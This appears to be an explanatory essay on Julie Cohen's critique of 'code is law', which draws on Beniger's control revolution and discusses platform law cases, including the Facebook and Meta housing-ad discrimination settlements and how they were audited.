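# Julie E. Cohen's "From Lex Informatica to the Control Revolution" and the limits of "code is law"

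## Two accounts of how software regulates behavior

*From Lex Informatica to the Control Revolution*, an essay by Georgetown University law and technology professor Julie E. Cohen, examines what networked digital technology does to courts, regulatory agencies and the other bodies that make and apply law. It appeared in volume 36, number 3 of the Berkeley Technology Law Journal (2021), in a symposium in memory of the legal scholar Joel Reidenberg. Cohen starts from Reidenberg's article "Lex Informatica" (1998) and Lawrence Lessig's book *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), which set the agenda for legal scholarship on digital technology. Both men had noticed that people who use a computer network run into limits that engineers built into the software and no legislature wrote.

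Much early writing about the internet treated it as a frontier beyond the reach of governments. Judge Frank Easterbrook, for a different reason, told legal scholars to leave its problems to judges, practicing lawyers and technologists. At a Chicago conference in 1996, he said that "the law of cyberspace" was no more a distinct subject than "the law of the horse", because it was a collection of questions from other areas of practice. Reidenberg and Lessig disagreed with both the frontier writers and Easterbrook.

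### How a setting becomes a rule

Reidenberg's title alludes to *Lex Mercatoria*, the merchant law of the Middle Ages. Traders who did business in many places developed customs that applied regardless of what the local sovereign decreed and assured them of basic fairness. As Margot Kaminski explains in *Technological “Disruption” of the Law’s Imagined Scene* (2021), an article in the same journal issue, people who exchange information across borders also need stable ground rules before they will trust one another. Reidenberg's new point was that technology already supplied some rules: "Technological capabilities and system design choices impose rules on participants." He called the rules about information that network design, technical standards and system settings impose on users *lex informatica*.

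One of his examples was the web browser, which, unlike a printed magazine, can record which pages its reader looks at. In the 1990s, browser makers shipped it with this recording turned on. That setting works as a default rule under which the browser collects personal data unless somebody stops it. If the technical standards underlying the browser allow users to refuse, its makers can offer a way to turn collection off. Otherwise, users cannot change the default. The software applies the rule every time a page loads, so nobody has to detect a breach or bring a case to enforce it.

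If engineers make policy when they pick standards and defaults, a government that waits for the finished product acts too late to shape those choices, and its regulations may "pertain to yesterday's technologies," as Reidenberg put it. He therefore described a shift from direct regulation toward indirect influence on technical development, with strong public oversight. He also wanted policymakers to use what he called policy technologies. For example, cryptography can let users withhold information that default settings would reveal, and labeling standards for web pages can let software filter out illegal material, though Kaminski notes that such filters often work badly. Reidenberg's approach did not rely on trust in business, and Paul Schwartz (2021), in a tribute in the same issue, recalls that he doubted industry self-regulation of privacy from the start of internet commerce.

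### Four constraints and a slogan

In *The Law of the Horse*, an article that responds to Easterbrook and introduces the book's argument, Lessig (1999) sorts constraints on behavior into four kinds. Law threatens punishment. The community punishes breaches of social norms, with a frown or a snub. Markets constrain by price. Architecture is the physical world, natural or built. For example, a wall stops a snoop, and a highway between two neighborhoods keeps them apart. Law and norms mostly take effect after a person acts, while prices and architecture constrain the person at the time of the act.

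Online, code takes the place of architecture. The simplest example is a site that requires a password. Lessig uses "code" to mean hardware as well as software.

A government can work through any of the four. If it wants people to smoke less, it can ban smoking in some places, tax cigarettes, pay for advertisements that make smoking look bad, or order manufacturers to cut the nicotine. The last of these regulates the "code" of the cigarette. Lessig thinks this indirect method will usually be the most effective one online, and that it is also the easiest to hide. A user who finds that an AOL chat room holds only 23 people will probably not realize that somebody chose that limit and could have chosen 230 instead. A government that regulates through such choices may avoid the political consequences of passing an open law.

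The slogan "code is law" comes from Lessig's book. James Grimmelmann (2005), in *Regulation by Software*, explains it as the idea that code does the work of law, but in an architectural way. Lessig did not claim that a program has legal authority, or that its restrictions deserve the respect people owe to law. Some writers at the time argued that the conditions built into a service's software are like a contract, since users accept them on signing up. Lessig, who taught contract law, replied that the two are alike in the way a lion is like a cat. Before enforcing a contract, a court can consider whether one party made a mistake, whether performance has become impossible, or whether the terms offend public policy. A program enforces its terms without this review. Lessig also thought code could be changed. His main objection to the frontier writers was that they mistook one design of the internet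 for its nature.

### Copy protection in both accounts

Copyright shows what each account can do, and Cohen also uses it as a test case. Around 2005, customers who bought a song from an online store such as iTunes downloaded an encrypted file that only the store's own program could play. As Grimmelmann describes it, the program decrypted the song and sent the sound to the speakers but never gave the customer the decrypted copy, which the customer might have passed to a friend. The software thus enforced the same restrictions that the store's license set out.

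Copyright law gives the owner less than that. Protection expires after a set term, and fair use lets people quote or parody a work without permission. Fair use is a defense, so when a critic copies a passage and the owner sues, the court can refuse to help the owner. An owner with copy-protection software doesn't need the court, because the software stops the critic from making the copy. A defense against a lawsuit is then of very little use to the critic.

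Lessig foresaw this in proposals by Mark Stefik, a researcher at Xerox PARC, for "trusted systems" that would let a publisher sell one reading of a book at one price and a hundred readings at another. Such a system would pass a work only to other systems that enforced the same terms. Developers could build it to respect fair use, but Lessig saw no reason to expect that, because "code writers have little incentive to make their product imperfect." In his terms, code was displacing a balance that law had struck, and lawmakers would have to respond. He thought Congress had responded in the wrong direction with the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. On Lessig's reading, the act forbids people to break copy protection even for uses that would not infringe copyright, so it protects the copy protection more strongly than the copyrighted work. He would have preferred a law that counted breaking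 copy protection against a defendant only when the defendant had actually infringed copyright.

Reidenberg's account starts earlier, with the design of the file format. It treats the music program as a bundle of default settings, so the questions are who wrote the format and whether it can express a permitted use, such as copying thirty seconds for a review. If it can't, neither the store nor the customer can add that ability afterward. A public authority that wanted to save fair use would have to raise the issue with engineers and standards bodies before the format spread. This advice is more practical than Lessig's for a government that hears about the format in time, but a government that hears too late is left with Lessig's.

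Even a standards body full of fair-use enthusiasts, however, would have difficulty writing fair use into software. Grimmelmann argues that Lessig was wrong to classify software as architecture. Like a wall, a program is automated, so it works without anyone in attendance, and immediate, so it prevents an act that law would punish later. But a program is also plastic. A programmer could write a virtual soda machine that refuses any customer who has ever kicked another machine, while no builder could make a wall that selective. Software can therefore apply rules of any complexity, but it leaves no room for discretion. Fair use requires discretion because it depends on the circumstances of each copy. A court judges those circumstances afterward and can consider facts that nobody foresaw, whereas a program must allow or block the copy immediately, based on the facts its programmer thought relevant.

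Grimmelmann finds other differences. Software can hide its rules. Most streaming players of the time, for example, had no button for saving a file, and many users probably did not realize that someone had left it out on purpose. People also cannot ignore software the way they can ignore law. Neighbors often settle their affairs by custom without learning what the law says, but a program applies its rule to every transaction, and parties who want a different result must undo it afterward. Software also fails suddenly, because whoever breaks into a program gains all the control that its programmer had. Grimmelmann thinks software suits an auction site like eBay, where everyone wants clear rules and a crash does not harm the goods, but he is much less hopeful about using it for copy protection.

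Grimmelmann's account has dated in one respect. It assumes that a programmer settles the response to every case in advance, which is true of a music player but less true of a system that sorts or predicts from patterns in large bodies of data, where no one wrote the rule down. He glimpsed this problem in Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion, whose programmers could not explain its moves.

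### Cohen's comparison

Cohen clearly prefers Reidenberg's account to Lessig's. She writes that Lessig's *Code* offers "a simple, flat taxonomy" of regulatory forces, which are supposedly distinct in kind and origin and compete for control of empty territory. She connects the book's interest in markets, norms and bottom-up solutions with the "New Chicago School," Lessig's name for his approach, and with the neoliberal mood of the 1990s. Reidenberg's thinking was shaped by European as well as North American ideas of regulation. He showed how the forces act on one another and looked for places where policymakers could intervene. Cohen finds it ironic that Lessig claimed to have the new theory, while Reidenberg, the more pragmatic writer, better understood how regulation works.

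This is a little hard on Lessig. The April 1999 draft of *The Law of the Horse* discusses how the four constraints interact and treats their origins as connected, since markets, for instance, exist only because property and contract law constitute them. Lessig also gives many cases of law reshaping code. Congress required digital audio tape recorders to limit serial copying after the technology made perfect copies possible, and it required digital telephone networks to allow police wiretaps after the switch to digital made tapping hard. Lessig also drafts a statute under which browsers would have a "kids-mode" that told websites the user was a minor and withheld everything else about the child. A regulator looking for ways to influence technical design could learn as much from these pages as from Reidenberg.

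The charge that Lessig trusts bottom-up solutions is even weaker. He discusses a protocol that would have let people state their privacy preferences and have their browsers negotiate with websites. He doubts that websites would adopt it while they could take the data for free, so he wants the state to give people a property right in their data. He makes a similar argument about junk email, where private blacklists had blocked innocent users along with the senders. He ends the article by warning that there is "nothing to guarantee that the regime of code will be a liberal regime."

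Only a narrower part of Cohen's criticism survives, but it is more interesting. In Lessig's account, law may gain or lose power, but it never becomes a different kind of thing. He calls law and code competing sovereigns in an arms race. In his diagrams, law is a single shape with arrows coming out of it, and he concedes in a footnote that they show only what governments do on purpose. Code may weaken a law's effect, but "the law on the books remains constant," and so, as far as a reader can tell, do the courts and agencies behind it.

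Other contributors to the symposium drew different lessons from Reidenberg. Sonia Katyal (2026), whose foreword to the issue went online separately five years after its cover date, wants scholars and lawmakers to return to his work and use it for reform, a project she calls "Lex Reformatica." Kaminski values Reidenberg for seeing that technology gives people new abilities as well as constraints, whereas much of Lessig's work is about stopping people from doing something bad. She argues that every law comes with an "imagined regulatory scene," a term from the legal scholars Jack Balkin and Reva Siegel for the typical situation lawmakers have in mind.

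The rules on photography are based on a scene in which the photographer stands nearby, the subject can see and shame them, and a fence can keep them out. When the camera is on a drone, the fence is useless and the photographer is out of reach, even though the law has not changed. Copyright was based on a similar scene, in which copying took effort and publishers could not watch readers at home. File sharing shifted that balance toward readers, and copy protection shifted it toward publishers. Kaminski concedes that such arguments can be conservative, since they tend to assume that the balance before the new technology was a good one.

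In Kaminski's account, the scene changes and lawmakers then argue over how to restore or revise it. Reidenberg too, as she describes him, had faith in good lawmaking and good institutions. Cohen doubts that anyone can take the institutions for granted. If a court orders a company to change how an algorithmic system treats people, she asks what continued compliance would mean, what an order against a small firm can plausibly require when larger firms design and run the system around it, and what sort of organization could check compliance on the public's behalf. A judge who rules once and closes the case cannot check ongoing compliance. Historians of industry have described how new means of observing and managing production, in what James Beniger called a "control revolution," changed the organizations that adopted them. Neither founding text, Cohen says, addressed how digital networks might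 change legal institutions themselves.

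## Beniger's control revolution, applied to courts, regulators and police

In *The Control Revolution* (1986), James Beniger asked why most workers in the richest countries had come to handle information for a living, and he traced this to the steam engine. Before steam, goods moved at the speed of a person, a horse or the wind, and a merchant could keep track of them with a ledger. Steam power made industrial processes faster, larger and more complicated, but the methods for tracking them lagged behind. Beniger called this lag a crisis of control. The control revolution consisted of the new ways of handling information that ended it.

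Railroads faced the crisis of control first. Trains that met on a single track couldn't steer around each other as coaches could, and some early wrecks were fatal. Companies also lost shipments and misplaced freight cars for months. *The Industrial Revolution and the Crisis of Control* (2008), a blogger's summary of Beniger's chapter on the period, describes the Western Railroad's response. The company used synchronized watches to control train movements, regulated what data employees collected and how they reported back, wrote down rules for making decisions, and set up three regional offices with clear lines of command. Only the watches were machinery, but Beniger counts bureaucracy, product standards and even advertising as information technology, as Cosma Shalizi points out in a 1995 review of *The Control Revolution*.

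Longer lines made the problem worse. In 1855 Daniel McCallum, general superintendent of the Erie Railroad, explained why large railroads were in financial trouble while small ones made a profit. The superintendent of a fifty-mile line could oversee it in person and know every employee, but nobody could run a five-hundred-mile line that way. McCallum divided the Erie into sections, put a superintendent in charge of each, and had them send detailed reports to headquarters. He also drew one of the first organizational charts.

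Other industries borrowed these methods when they ran into the same problem. The steelmaker Andrew Carnegie used vouchers to compile detailed statements of his costs. Factories sent each order through the works with a numbered slip listing the departments it had to visit, and foremen wrote on the slip which machines, workers, time and materials it used. Once factories could produce goods day and night, manufacturers had to find buyers for them, so they took up marketing. Shalizi describes a loop in which faster industry requires better control, which in turn makes new kinds of industry possible. Beniger saw the computer as a continuation of this process.

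### Three lessons from the factory

Cohen draws three lessons from the historians about how a control revolution affects organizations. The first is that it changes how they produce things. Managers with better records could study how one machine's settings affected output, or how demand varied by region and season. They could also combine the two, and rearrange a workshop or a supply chain to suit a pattern of sales.

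It also changes what the organization produces. When companies became able to manage food production and distribution over long distances, they moved toward processed food in standard packages, sold through self-service supermarkets. Customers who serve themselves need uniform packets because no grocer is there to weigh out flour for each of them. The companies had paid for a system that handled uniform goods well, so they chose goods to suit it.

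Cohen's last lesson concerns why organizations produce, meaning for whose benefit. She relies on the labor historians Harry Braverman and Sanford Jacoby. The new systems needed managers to run them, which suited people who wanted to shift control of production from workers to the owners of capital. On the railroads, according to *The Chandlerian Panopticon*, a study of the surveillance of workers and managers between 1850 and 1890, the company's structure also let it monitor the supervisors. Cohen calls the reasons for this outcome historically contingent. Changes in finance and a political climate that favored markets also contributed, and she does not think the technology made the outcome inevitable.

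Cohen extends the argument from factories to law by defining an organization so that a court is one in the same sense that Amazon is. Contract law is not an organization, but its rules assume that certain kinds of organization will interpret and apply them. Cohen therefore finds it "utterly naïve" to have supposed that the lessons of the control revolution would not apply to legal institutions.

### Disputes, regulation and surveillance

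Networked systems have made it easy to settle small disputes without a judge. A customer whose parcel never arrives complains to the online store, and the store's own process decides who gets the money. In large disputes, such as mass injury cases and big regulatory suits, the parties now build their own organizations to produce and manage settlements, and Cohen thinks the courts supervise these only nominally. The work involves people who administer payments and document compliance, as well as auditors, specialized arbitrators and investors who finance lawsuits.

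The process usually ends in a payment or a list of changes that a company has agreed to make, and seldom in a published opinion that explains what the defendant did wrong. In a legal system based on precedent, the next person with the same complaint then has no ruling to cite. But Cohen may overstate the loss. She cites an article by Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog whose title calls the privacy settlements of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, a "new common law." If lawyers can read settlements as precedent, settlements are less opaque to them than she suggests. On who benefits from the new arrangements, she reports only that legal scholars disagree.

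Regulators that oversee banks, hospitals, aircraft or pollution must now evaluate what companies tell them about automated systems, and agencies that pay benefits or collect taxes use such systems themselves. As a result, Cohen argues, agencies increasingly issue guidance documents, statements of best practice and consent decrees (settlements in which a company accepts binding obligations) instead of formal rules and definite enforcement orders. Buying software becomes a way of making policy, because an agency that chooses a system for handling benefit claims also chooses, perhaps without noticing, how it will treat claimants. Outside auditors and software vendors do some of the work that officials used to do.

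Some scholars welcome this as enlightened self-governance by industry. Cohen doubts that it has made oversight more effective, and adds that automated systems give companies new ways to cheat that are hard to detect. She cites research on diesel emissions tests and an investigation that found fake industry comments had overwhelmed the Federal Communications Commission when it was rolling back its net neutrality rules.

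Police and national security officers once had to follow a suspect, search a house or tap a telephone line. They can now remotely collect the traces that people's phones and computers leave behind. To use these traces, agencies have acquired tools for searching devices, analyzing images, correlating locations and predicting crime, and the results also need evaluation. Managers oversee some of the new surveillance, but some appears to operate outside existing constitutional and statutory protections, as when government agencies buy cellphone location data from commercial brokers. Many programs belong to no single organization because they grew out of purchases from vendors, partnerships with companies or cooperation between police forces, so a citizen who objects may not know which body to complain to.

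Cohen concludes that networked technologies give law a new subject to govern and also change governance "from the inside out," producing organizations that resemble the ones in law school courses "only vestigially and incidentally." In Lessig's account, by contrast, code could take over some of law's role without changing what kind of thing law is. The phrase "from the inside out" fits a benefits agency that has automated its decisions. It fits the online store less well, because the disputes there have gone elsewhere and the court itself has hardly changed.

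### From firms to courts

Cohen is careful about determinism. She notes that Beniger rejected rigidly deterministic explanations and thought that technical, economic and social changes were coupled, some tightly and some loosely. She calls networked technology a "catalyst," which implies that the other ingredients must already be present. Railroad history supports her caution. Many managers resisted relying on the telegraph to run their trains until decades after the Civil War, even at the Erie and the Pennsylvania, two of the more technically progressive lines.

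The more serious difficulty is that firms and courts change for different reasons. Richard John's *Elaborations, Revisions, Dissents* (1997) reviews twenty years of debate over Alfred Chandler, the business historian whose work influenced Beniger. Chandler accepted that executives might adopt a new technology for many reasons, including a wish for social control. But he thought that only the firms that used it to become more efficient stayed prosperous in the long run, so competition determined which forms of organization lasted. Courts face no such competition, so a badly organized court keeps its jurisdiction while its litigants wait.

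Chandler also found that big managed firms came to dominate oil refining and steel, while textiles and shoes stayed with smaller producers because the technology of those trades gave size less of an advantage. So even if a court is an organization like any other, someone needs to show that judging benefits from size as oil refining does. It probably does for small consumer complaints, which are numerous and much alike, but probably less so for custody cases. Chandler's explanation is also disputed. The historian Charles Maier, whom John quotes, doubted that Chandler had shown organization, rather than the state or the work force, to be the critical cause.

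*Imperial Origins of the Large Corporation* (2025) goes further and traces modern management to the US Army. The War Department began reforming its administration in 1817 to keep control of officers, soldiers and workers spread over a continent that the United States was conquering. By the time merchants in the Atlantic ports took an interest in railroads, in the late 1820s and 1830s, the Army already had salaried career managers, divisions and departments, and a system of reports and surveillance. Between 1824 and 1838 it lent trained engineers to canal, road and railroad projects, including the Baltimore and Ohio, which became a model for later lines. Shalizi had complained thirty years earlier that Beniger said very little about the military.

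This history hurts Cohen's argument by weakening the idea that steam set off the change, since the Army reorganized before there were trains. But it also helps her by showing that a public body can go through a control revolution without competitors to force it, which her argument about courts and agencies requires. Beniger had a civilian example too. The 1986 Kirkus review of his book mentions that the federal government tabulated the 1890 census with Herman Hollerith's punch cards. The Army's example also bears on who benefits. The accounting historians Keith Hoskin and Richard Macve asked why early railroads adopted elaborate management when they could earn easy returns without it, and answered that it gave the companies power over labor.

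Cohen illustrates her thesis but does not quantify it. In discussing the three cases, she does not say how many disputes have left the courts, what share of enforcement actions end in consent decrees, or when either trend began. Her evidence is in the footnotes, and some of the dates there fit her thesis poorly. The article she cites on how companies bring legal disputes in-house appeared in 1999, and one on the private role in public governance appeared in 2000. Scholars were therefore already writing about both trends while Amazon and Google were still young companies.

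Deregulation could explain much of what Cohen describes. A company can keep its customers' disputes out of court without any computer, by putting an arbitration clause in its contracts, as long as judges will enforce it. Cohen partly concedes the point later in the essay, where she connects the transfer of governance to private bodies with neoliberalism and private economic power's success in escaping the law. She could reply that the legal change made private settlement possible and the technology made it cheap. That is plausible, but to show it she would need a comparison, for instance between places that adopted the same technology under different arbitration laws.

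Caseloads are another possible explanation. A judge with thousands of claims over the same drug has good reason to welcome a managed settlement, whatever software the parties use. This fits Beniger's account, in which traffic first outgrows the existing means of control and new information systems are then developed in response. Cohen starts with the information systems and never identifies a crisis in the courts comparable to Beniger's train wrecks. An explanation based on caseloads therefore competes with her version of the control revolution but fits his rather well.

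The surveillance case best withstands these objections. Police could not buy records of people's movements until phones began recording them, and neither deregulation nor a backlog of cases would have produced those records. The argument about regulators is weaker because agencies might have preferred guidance to formal rules for political reasons, although they do have to judge systems that did not exist before. Private dispute resolution provides the weakest evidence about technology of the three.

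### Who directs the change

In the 2021 essay, Cohen says that some of the restructuring is the deliberate work of self-interested people and some of it is unintended. She gives the deliberate efforts much more importance in *Oligarchy, State, and Cryptopia* (2025). By oligarchy she means the use of extreme personal wealth to obtain and protect lasting personal advantage. She argues that the largest technology companies provide services that people and governments cannot avoid using, and that a few very rich men personally control these companies. These men say they want deregulation, but their wealth depends on the state, so they don't want the state to disappear. They want institutions they can direct more easily. Her two main examples are cryptocurrency finance, which would take money out of state control, and the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), through which Elon Musk and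 a team of programmers began reorganizing the federal government in 2025.

The usual theory of regulation would not have predicted DOGE. As Jodi Short explained in a 2025 review for Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, businesses often talk about deregulation but want rules that protect their markets, and the agencies had survived generations of deregulatory politics. Ignacio Cofone, who reviewed Cohen's article for Jotwell in 2026, adds that the industrialists of the railroad age controlled the economy, whereas people now depend on technology companies' systems to speak and do business, and governments sometimes depend on them to govern.

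This is a more definite answer than the 2021 essay gave to the question of who benefits from the changes, but it also changes the explanation. Musk gained access to the agencies because a president gave it to him. Control of government data systems was a powerful tool once he was inside, but his access had a political cause, and a different election result would have prevented it. Cohen calls her account of this form of power speculative, and Short wrote in June 2025 that it remained to be seen how DOGE would ultimately reshape the agencies.

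Hartzog, who co-wrote the article on privacy settlements, has since reached a bleaker conclusion than Cohen's. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, Hartzog and Silbey (2026) call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions," including the rule of law, universities and the press. They give three reasons. People who hand skilled tasks to a machine lose the skill, and their organization loses its expertise. Automated decisions leave out the points where somebody might have objected or reconsidered. And people who deal with machines interact less with one another, so they stop forming the shared commitments that keep an institution going. They argue that all three effects follow from using AI as its designers intended, whatever the motives of the people who deploy it.

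Hartzog and Silbey disagree with Cohen, who commented on a draft of their paper, partly because they define institutions differently. For them, an institution consists of the norms and values of a field such as law or medicine, and courts and hospitals are the organizations that put them into practice. A court could therefore keep its building, budget and judges while the institution of law died. Cohen counts the court itself as an institution and would say it had been transformed. Their substantive disagreement is about adaptation. Hartzog and Silbey's example of a healthy organization finding a new purpose is the March of Dimes, a charity that turned to preventing birth defects after the polio vaccine succeeded. They expect AI to make organizations too rigid for this, while in Cohen's account information technology keeps making organizations change.

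Hartzog and Silbey's claim is also the harder one to support, because they argue mainly from how AI systems are designed, and the same design can have different effects in different places. Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, replied in January 2026 by asking what they were comparing AI with. He argued that a comparison with a competent human lawyer is beside the point for someone who cannot afford one, because the alternative to imperfect help from a machine is no help. Paul Horwitz, who discussed the exchange in Jotwell in April 2026, thinks this reply somewhat misses the point, and he praises Hartzog and Silbey for looking at institutions as social processes and not only at what they produce. But he observes that trust in institutions had been falling for years, and that their members had stopped deferring to their roles and rules well before AI arrived, so AI may have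 sped up a decline that had other causes. Cohen's view leaves more room for action, since an institution that is still changing can change in more than one direction. She thinks lawyers have choices to make about what courts and agencies become, and that many of her colleagues have been too attached to the old institutions to make those choices.

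## Four legal responses to platforms, tested on Facebook and other cases

Cohen describes her colleagues' attachment to the old institutions as grief. She sorts a quarter century of legal scholarship on digital technology, which she calls techlaw, into the psychiatrist Elisabeth Kübler-Ross's five stages: denial, anger, bargaining, depression and acceptance. The first four correspond to legal positions that people still hold. Cohen admits that this scheme is reductive and says she does not mean to dismiss the works she classifies. But labeling an argument as a stage of grief is not a reason to abandon it, so her criticism of each position depends on the cases that support it.

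### Free speech, filters and gatekeepers

Denial is the claim that nothing fundamental about a legal subject has changed. Cohen's main example is the First Amendment, which limits what the government may do about speech. When platforms began to expel unwanted speakers, some scholars answered that private companies may expel anyone they like. Others compared platforms to company towns, whose private owners had to let people speak in the streets. Some supporters dropped that comparison once the people being expelled were white supremacists. Conservatives proposed treating platforms as common carriers, like telephone companies.

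Cohen objects that none of these arguments deals with how platforms spread speech. A platform ranks and recommends posts according to what it predicts will hold people's attention, and removing one speaker afterward leaves that system in place. The doctrine also assumes that listeners are rational and will reject a bad idea once they hear it debated.

The Supreme Court took up the question in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws restricting platforms' power to remove users or posts. It sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered the laws' full range of applications. Justice Elena Kagan also wrote for the majority that a platform that applies its own content standards to a feed is making protected editorial choices, much as a newspaper does. Cohen would recognize this reasoning, which rests partly on a 1974 newspaper case. The majority did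 not decide whether it holds for feeds that "respond solely to how users act online," and Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company expresses anything when it lets an AI tool decide what is hateful. In September 2025, the federal appeals court that covers California refused to strike down that state's limits on personalized feeds for minors, because whether such a feed is expressive depends on how it works. Courts have thus started to ask Cohen's question, but within existing First Amendment doctrine.

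Cohen uses "anger" to mean the cyberlibertarian's resentment of gatekeepers, and she says she has spent time in this stage herself. In the copyright disputes, scholars opposed proposals for automatic filters on file-sharing sites because no filter could apply fair use, the difficulty Grimmelmann described. They had a point, but the platforms built filters anyway. YouTube's Content ID lets large copyright owners block a matching video or collect its advertising revenue. The public had no say in the design because the legislative fight had ended in stalemate. The European Union passed a law in 2019, and its highest court upheld it in 2022 on the understanding that filters must adequately distinguish lawful uploads from unlawful ones. This requirement is better for users in principle, but it does not improve software's ability to recognize parody.

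Cohen finds both anger and denial in the defense of Section 230, the 1996 law that shields platforms from most civil liability for what users post and lets them moderate as they choose. *Moody* has made this defense harder, because if a feed is the platform's own expression, it is not obvious why a law about other people's speech should protect it. In August 2024 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia used this reasoning to let a mother sue TikTok, which had recommended a "blackout challenge" video to her ten-year-old daughter, who died attempting it. Another appeals court disagreed in 2025, holding that Section 230 barred a suit blaming Facebook's algorithm for radicalizing the gunman in the 2015 Charleston church shooting.

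### Bargaining over housing advertisements

Bargaining relies on the hope that small adjustments will be enough. Cohen thinks it can work only if the parties have roughly equal power and both know which changes would be effective. A platform that can afford years of litigation has little reason to concede anything, and if it keeps its systems secret, the other side cannot know what to ask for. Her discussion of biased algorithms draws on the lawsuits over Facebook's housing advertisements.

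The Fair Housing Act forbids discriminatory housing ads. In March 2018 the National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued Facebook for letting landlords and brokers hide their ads from protected groups. Facebook settled the suit in March 2019 and agreed to restrict the targeting options for housing, job and credit ads. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) also brought a charge against Facebook that year.

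It also agreed to change Lookalike Audiences, a tool that takes an advertiser's list of people, such as past customers, and finds other Facebook users who resemble them. For the three restricted kinds of ad, Facebook replaced it with Special Ad Audiences, which did the same without considering age, gender, relationship status, religious or political views, school, zip code or the "interested in" field of a user's profile.

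Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, tested whether the change made a difference. They took lists of 10,000 people from public voter records, with a known mix of men and women, and had Facebook build both kinds of audience from each list. They ran the same ad to both audiences and compared who saw it. When the list contained only women, the ordinary tool produced an audience that was 96.1 percent women, and the tool without access to gender produced one that was 91.2 percent women. Results for age were similarly close.

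Facebook does not report the race of the people who see an ad, so the researchers estimated it from how much each new audience overlapped with large lists of Black and white voters in North Carolina. The Special Ad audience built from Black voters included 62 percent of the large Black list and 12 percent of the white one, compared with 61 and 16 percent for the ordinary tool. The researchers repeated the test with twenty fresh samples for each race and found that the skew persisted with the Special Ad tool, though it was slightly smaller. These figures cover only the voters on the lists, who were a small part of each audience, and the researchers call them suggestive.

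This happens because other data can stand in for the missing fields. A system that knows which pages people visit and what they click on can find users who behave like the women on a list without learning that they are women. Many weak clues together can indicate gender, even if no single one does. The researchers also simulated an employer looking for more people like its current staff. They used Facebook's own employees as the list, and the resulting audience for a job ad was 88 percent men, compared with 54 percent for an audience built from random phone numbers.

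Bias can also enter later, when Facebook decides which members of an audience will see an ad. Each time a user opens the app, ads compete in an auction. An ad's score is the advertiser's bid multiplied by the estimated chance that this user will respond, plus a measure of the ad's quality. If the system predicts that women are more likely to click on supermarket jobs, it will show those jobs to women even when the advertiser wanted to reach everyone. Sapiezynski and colleagues ran different job ads to the same roughly balanced audience. The users who were shown supermarket jobs were 72 percent female, while those shown jobs in artificial intelligence were 66 percent male. Some advertisers whom ProPublica interviewed were surprised to learn that they could not reach a diverse audience even if they tried.

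The researchers did not accuse Facebook of breaking the settlement. It had removed the fields as promised, but the parties had agreed on an inadequate remedy. HUD nearly made the same mistake on a larger scale. In August 2019 it proposed a rule that would have helped companies defend against discrimination claims by showing that their models did not rely on protected characteristics or close substitutes for them. Cohen cites the study as evidence for her view that such limited changes "only make problems of bias more intractable." The study's results support a milder criticism, since the new audiences were mostly slightly less skewed than the old ones.

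### A numerical target for an algorithm

The federal government's next settlement took a different approach. The Justice Department announced it in June 2022 along with the case it resolved, the department's first challenge to algorithmic discrimination under the Fair Housing Act. According to the department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, Facebook's parent company had to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing and pay a penalty of $115,054, the most the act then allowed. Meta also had to build a system, which it called the Variance Reduction System, to reduce disparities in who was shown housing ads.

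Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain how the system is measured. The starting point is the set of users who fit the advertiser's criteria and have seen any ad on Meta in the past thirty days. A group's eligible ratio is its share of all the ad showings, or impressions, that those users received. Its delivery ratio is its share of the impressions of the particular housing ad. The variance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two ratios across all groups:

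variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

Suppose men and women each have an eligible ratio of 0.5, but men receive 40 percent of the ad's impressions and women receive 60 percent. Each group's share differs from its eligible ratio by 0.1. The variance is half the sum of those differences, or 10 percent, the share of impressions that would have to move from women to men to close the gap. Meta's software checks this figure while the ad runs and raises or lowers the bid for particular users to bring the ratios closer together.

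The parties agreed on targets in January 2023. For housing ads with at least 1,000 impressions, variance had to be no more than 10 percent by gender in 91.7 percent of ads and by race in 81 percent. Users report their own gender, but Meta has to estimate race from surnames and zip codes. The 2019 settlement had required Facebook's audience tool to ignore zip codes. Three years later Meta was using them to check whether its ads were reaching Black users, since it could hardly correct a racial skew without being allowed to measure it.

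The consulting firm Guidehouse checked compliance. Its reports cover how Meta sampled users, estimated their race, added up impressions and calculated the results. Meta proposed the firm and paid it, with the Justice Department's consent. As Imana and colleagues point out, Guidehouse worked from summary data that Meta supplied every four months. It had no special access to Meta's internal data, ran no test ads and learned nothing about costs.

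The researchers tested the system with 36 pairs of identical ads, with a budget of $20 each, and labeled one ad in each pair as housing so that the system would apply to it. The ads were really for things like golf, a hair product and university courses, because Meta can reject a real housing ad that lacks the label. In all 18 pairs used to measure variance by race, the variance was above 10 percent without the system and below 10 percent with it. With the system, it was below 5 percent in 15 of those pairs. There was less variance by gender to correct, since it was under 5 percent without the system in 15 of the 18 pairs used to measure it.

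So the system did what the agreement required. But ads run under it reached 9.8 percent fewer people on average, and reaching a thousand people cost 12 percent more. In four of six closer comparisons using the hair-product ad, both groups saw less of it, which researchers call leveling down. This loss of reach was avoidable, because when the researchers split the same $20 equally among four separate campaigns for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, they generally reached more people in every group than Meta's system did.

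The targets also allow very uneven delivery. They count impressions instead of people, so if the eligible ratios for men and women are equal, showing an ad once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman counts as fair. They also count every ad equally, however many impressions it receives. In a sample of 32,867 political ads, used as a stand-in for housing ads, the largest 19 percent received 79 percent of the impressions. Meta could therefore meet the target for race while leaving most impressions uncorrected. The researchers show that the terms permit this, not that Meta has done it. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, a guide for lawyers from the nonprofit Upturn, adds that the system covers only race and gender. The government's complaint had also alleged discrimination by religion, disability, family status and national origin.

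Meta had voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, but in a small test it changed delivery much less for those labels than for housing. The researchers ran one ad, the hair-product ad, under different labels to three audiences with equal numbers of Black and white people. With no label, 60 to 65 percent of its impressions went to Black users. With the housing label, the figure was 43 or 44 percent, close to the researchers' estimate of the eligible ratio. With the job and credit labels, it was 55 to 60 percent. Meta said it was using the same framework for all three labels, and the clearest difference was that only the housing targets were legally binding.

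### The settlement after its deadline

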